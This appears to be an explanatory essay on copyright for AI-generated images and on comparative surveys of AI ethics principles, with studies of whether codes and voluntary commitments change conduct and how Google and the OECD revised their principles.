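By the time Fjeld returned to the subject with two researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, anyone could make such images by typing a description. Mahari, Fjeld and Epstein (2023), in *Generative AI is a minefield for copyright law*, begin with Jason Allen, who won an art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture made using the image generator Midjourney. They point out that the process was far from fully automated, since Allen went through about 900 iterations over 80 hours.

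American copyright law doesn't reward effort as such. The Supreme Court held in 1991 that a telephone directory was not protected merely because compiling it had taken work. Protection depends on whether a person created the expression, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) interprets this requirement fairly strictly. After considering more than 10,000 comments, the Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the result with the technology then available. It compared revising a prompt to rolling dice again, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. A person can still own what she contributes herself, such as her own drawing that remains visible in the output, or creative changes she makes afterwards. Mathur (2025), in *Recent Developments in AI, Art & Copyright*, sums up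 the Office's position by calling human authorship the cornerstone of protection.

On this reasoning, the painter in the example has a better claim than Allen if parts of her paintings remain recognisable in the images, but her claim covers only those parts. If the model has only learned her style, she has no copyright in the result, because copyright has never protected style.

The courts have ruled on the easiest case, a work said to be made by AI alone. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture that he said his system, the Creativity Machine, had made on its own, and he named the machine as the author. The Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld that decision, holding that a human being must be the author of a work in the first instance. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's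 appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) that this leaves the appeals court's ruling in place without endorsing it, and that the Supreme Court could still take up the question in another case.

Allen's case is harder, because he claims to be the author himself. The Copyright Office was willing to consider his own edits to the picture but wanted him to give up any claim to what Midjourney generated. He refused and sued. In August 2025 he asked a federal judge in Colorado to rule in his favour, comparing his use of AI to a photographer's use of a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The government asked for the opposite ruling in January 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants'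 Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Allen is claiming expression that Midjourney created.

The comparison with a camera has a precedent in an 1884 case, in which the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and light. Allen can argue that he also arranged his picture, using words, and kept going until it matched what he had in mind. But the photographer could see what was in front of the lens and move it, whereas Allen had to enter a prompt and wait for the result. If the judge decides that 900 rounds of prompting amount to control, many people who work with image generators will have copyrights to license. If not, artists in Allen's position will depend even more on the kind of contracts Fjeld and Kortz wanted lawyers to write, which still wouldn't stop a stranger from selling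 the picture on mugs.

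## Other surveys of principles, and whether principles change conduct

All 36 documents that Fjeld and her colleagues compared call for fairness, but two larger surveys found no principle that every document shares. In one of them, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 documents and found that even the most common principle, transparency, was missing from 11.

### Two larger surveys

Fjeld's team picked influential documents, whereas Jobin and colleagues tried to collect every document they could find. Jobin's team went through four web pages that listed AI principles, checked the first 200 results of each Google search, and followed references from one document to the next. They stopped on 23 April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its principles. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 tags. Two researchers then sorted the tags on ethical principles,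 about a third of the total, into eleven groups. Because they sorted only after reading everything, they kept rare ideas such as solidarity, which has its own group although only six documents mention it. Fjeld's team had closed its list of principles after about twenty documents.

Corrêa and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, collected 200 documents from two online collections and web searches. Each member of the team read a share of the documents and recorded the principles in them, and one member then reviewed all 200. They sorted the principles into seventeen groups, giving an idea its own group only if it had more than ten mentions. Fair competition, which Fjeld's list had left out, shares a group with cooperation and open source, so readers still can't tell how many organisations wanted to restrain dominant companies.

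The table compares coverage in the three surveys. *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, a press release reprinted by Lab Manager, gives the top five figures for the largest survey.

| | Fjeld and colleagues | Jobin and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 36 | 84 | 200 |
| Fairness or justice | 100% | 81% | 75.5% |
| Transparency | 94% | 87% | 82.5% |
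| Accountability or responsibility | 97% | 71% | 67% |
| Privacy | 97% | 56% | 68.5% |
| Safety, security or avoiding harm | 81% | 71% | 78% |

Fjeld's figures are the highest in every row. Luck is very unlikely to explain the difference on fairness. If 81% of all AI principles documents called for fairness, all thirty-six documents would call for it in only about one in 2,000 random samples of that size.

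The definitions of fairness don't explain much of the difference either. Jobin and colleagues included remedies and the right to challenge a decision in a broad fairness category, which should have raised their figure. Fjeld's team counted both under accountability. But Jobin's team found documents that treat discrimination as a form of harm, and a coder might have filed some of those under "non-maleficence", the duty to avoid harm. Fjeld's team also counted a call for representative data as fairness, though an engineer might want such data only for accuracy.

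The choice of documents probably matters more. The 84 documents include reports on automated driving and on AI in radiology, whose authors had less reason to cover every general concern. Fjeld's definition excluded most such texts. A well-known general statement is also more likely to have had many contributors, each with a concern to add.

For privacy, differing definitions probably explain more of the gap. Jobin and colleagues counted only references to privacy and to personal or private information, and put consent under freedom and autonomy. Fjeld's broader privacy theme includes consent.

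Some of the agreement between the two surveys comes from counting the same texts twice. Fjeld's thirty-six documents and the 84 both include The Public Voice's guidelines, Smart Dubai's principles, Google's principles and the Toronto Declaration. Neither survey includes a document from an African country, and Corrêa and colleagues found only one. They suspect that their method is partly responsible, because seventeen of the African Union's fifty-five members already had data protection or privacy laws, which a search for AI guidelines would miss.

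### The same word with different demands

Jobin and colleagues describe a global convergence on five principles, but they emphasise disagreements about those principles more than Fjeld's team does. The documents they reviewed differ on what a principle means, why it matters, whom it applies to and how to carry it out. On transparency, for example, some call for organisations to disclose source code, while others call for information about a system's limits or who has invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit groups tend to propose audits, while companies mostly propose technical solutions. On responsibility, the documents name developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry, and they differ on whether an AI system could itself be held to account.

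The meaning of fairness varies just as much. Corrêa and colleagues contrast an Internet Society paper, which connects fairness with economic opportunities for all, with a set of principles from New Zealand calling for AI systems that "do not unjustly harm" people. A company could satisfy the second by withdrawing a biased product, but that would not help it meet the first.

Some demands also conflict. A developer may need more data about a minority group to make a model fairer to its members, but they may have good reasons to withhold it. Jobin and colleagues found little guidance on which principle should take priority. Counting the documents that list each principle doesn't resolve this, because most organisations that care about both will list both.

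Researchers still use the eight themes as a summary of what the field agrees on. In *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025) compared them with the findings of nine other reviews to identify the principles that recurred most often. They matched these to the seven requirements in the European Union expert group's 2019 guidelines. They left out professional responsibility, which was also common across the reviews, because the EU list has no equivalent. They then built a method for scoring AI systems on the seven requirements, using algorithms designed to rank web pages.

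The match with the EU list is partly circular, since Fjeld's and Jobin's teams both included the EU guidelines in their samples. One of the ten reviews, by Luciano Floridi and colleagues, is also among the 84 documents. If researchers keep combining surveys in this way, the same few texts could look like a broad consensus.

### Whether principles are enough

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that AI ethics borrowed its approach from medicine without the conditions that make it work there. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. An engineer who builds a bank's lending model owes no such duty to loan applicants, and her employer answers to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional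 bodies that can punish doctors who ignore those principles.

Without a common aim, people with opposed interests can agree only on abstract words. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises this part of the argument with the example of "fair", a word everyone can accept but which then hides the political disagreement about what fairness requires. This fits what the surveys found, and it suggests that a high count for a principle may sometimes be a sign of vagueness.

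The comparison with medicine explains why principles might fail, but it doesn't measure whether they do. AI development can also gain some of what it lacks compared with medicine. The EU's AI Act, for instance, provides some of the legal accountability that was missing in 2019, though it doesn't make AI development a profession with a duty to the people it affects.

Luke Munn goes further in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022). He calls AI principles meaningless because their terms are vague and contested, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. He also calls them isolated, because engineers train and work in places that largely ignore ethics. Instead of principles, he favors broader work on justice and narrower work on matters like accuracy and auditing. But Fjeld's team found audits among the accountability principles in the documents, and Munn's objection is weaker against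 a promise to let an outsider inspect a system than against a promise to be fair.

Fjeld and her colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They call principles "a starting place for governance" and expect a set of principles to do little by itself, since they think its effect depends on the laws, policies and professional habits around it. They thereby concede most of Mittelstadt's argument but not Munn's, because a text that does little alone may still help a legislator or an employee who wants to raise an objection.

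In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) gathered publicly available methods and tools and classified them so that a developer could look for help with a given principle at each stage of building a machine-learning system. They cite a survey in which 79% of tech workers said they wanted practical resources for ethical questions. But the tools were unevenly distributed across the classification, and their usefulness was uncertain.

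They also compare two kinds of design to a speed camera and a speed bump. A driver can speed past the camera in an emergency and accept the fine, but the bump slows down even ambulances. They prefer the camera because it makes people decide. A comparable tool might let a developer release a model that had failed a fairness test, but only after she had given her reasons and signed them. Smart Dubai's self-assessment tool can give a poor score but imposes no penalty, like a speed camera without fines.

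### Developers who read a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran an experiment on whether a written code changes decisions, reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. The ACM intends its code as a basis for ethical decision making.

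Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then answered the same eleven questions, based mostly on dilemmas that developers had described online. One asked whether they would copy data to a personal hard drive and work from home, or stay late at the office.

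Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to either students' or professionals' answers to any question. One question resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected official tests and reduced pollution only during them. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 21 of 49 (43%) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of 56 (38%) of those who had not. This difference is the opposite of what the code should produce, but it could easily be due to chance.

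The experiment could have missed a useful effect. With groups of about fifty, a standard test has a good chance of detecting only differences of around 27 percentage points or more. A code that changed the mind of one developer in ten would be useful, but an experiment of this size would probably miss it. The question about the hard drive also left little room for improvement, because 84% of professionals in both groups chose to stay at work.

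The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the study compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics. McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do in an imaginary job, where refusing an order had no real consequences. They also tested only the effect of reading a professional code once, whereas an AI company might train its staff in its principles or require a review before each release.

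Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people who had a code of ethics made fewer unethical decisions, but others found no effect. The most encouraging result in this experiment was that none of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, while some of the other students had. However, the researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such stories may be more cautious to begin with.

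### Companies that made promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, most of them more specific than a typical set of AI principles. They promised, for example, to have outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

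The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is inconsistent with the company scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

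Two researchers answered every question separately, a safeguard that Fjeld's team did not use. They agreed 76% of the time and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Because the answers were split almost evenly between yes and no, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, would be roughly 0.5. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. For instance, it is hard to say what a company must do to "advance privacy".

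They scored disclosure, so a zero means they found no adequate public evidence. A company may have had good reason to keep its security measures secret. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made audio and images, partly because those that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

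The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the promises changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, but they might have done so anyway because it is good advertising. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed next, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. To isolate the effect of signing, they would have needed to know what the companies did beforehand and what similar companies did without signing. They recommend that companies report on their progress six months after making such commitments, which would help with the first problem.

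### How Google and the OECD revised their principles

Two of the best-known documents in Fjeld's sample have changed since she and her colleagues read them. On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 principles with a shorter statement under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The new version omits the old one's closing list of applications that Google would not pursue. That list covered weapons, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and it included the company's promise about international law and human rights.

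In the announcement, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior executives at the company, described a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims.

The change would barely alter Google's entry in Fjeld's table. The new principles still call for human oversight, testing, privacy and the avoidance of unfair bias, so they would count towards many of the same themes. They would also still count as referring to human rights, because Google now promises oversight and due diligence to align its work with international law and human rights. Outsiders could check the old promise, which ruled out certain products, against what Google sold. The new one is harder for them to check because it describes a process that takes place mostly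 inside the company.

The deletion suggests that Google's promise on weapons had become inconvenient, since a company has little reason to remove a restriction that doesn't limit what it wants to do. It doesn't show how many contracts, if any, Google had turned down because of the promise. Morley and colleagues had called the agreement on AI principles "fragile" in 2019, partly because no law stopped a company from adopting different principles whenever it wanted.

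The OECD's May 2024 revision mostly added demands. It kept the five principles and five recommendations to governments, but added a call for ways to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This is still weaker than the Public Voice's duty of termination. The revision also addresses misinformation, responsible business conduct and the misuse of AI systems, and refers explicitly to environmental sustainability, which only 14 of the 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' survey had mentioned.

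The EU's AI Act also borrows from the OECD text. Its definition of an AI system is close to the one the OECD adopted in November 2023, although a definition alone places no duty on anyone. The principles remain a recommendation, which governments can ignore without penalty. But changing them requires the agreement of the OECD's members, whereas Google could drop its promise on weapons without asking anyone outside the company.
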